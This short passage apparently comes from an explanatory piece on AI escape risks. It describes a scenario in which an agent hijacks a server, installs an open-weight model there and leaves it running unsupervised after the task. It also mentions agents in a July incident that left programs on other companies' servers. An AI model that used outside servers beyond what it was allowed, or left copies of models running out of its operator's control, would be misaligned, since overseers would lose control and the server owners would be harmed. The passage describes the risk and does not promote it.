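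An agent could also cause a full escape without a goal of keeping any model running. It might install an open-weight model on a hijacked server to help with its task, then finish the task and stop. If it had not told the second model when to stop, that model could continue a job that no longer mattered, on a machine the operator didn't control. The small programs that the July agents left on other companies' servers depended on the models at OpenAI for instructions, but a model installed on such a server could write its own instructions.
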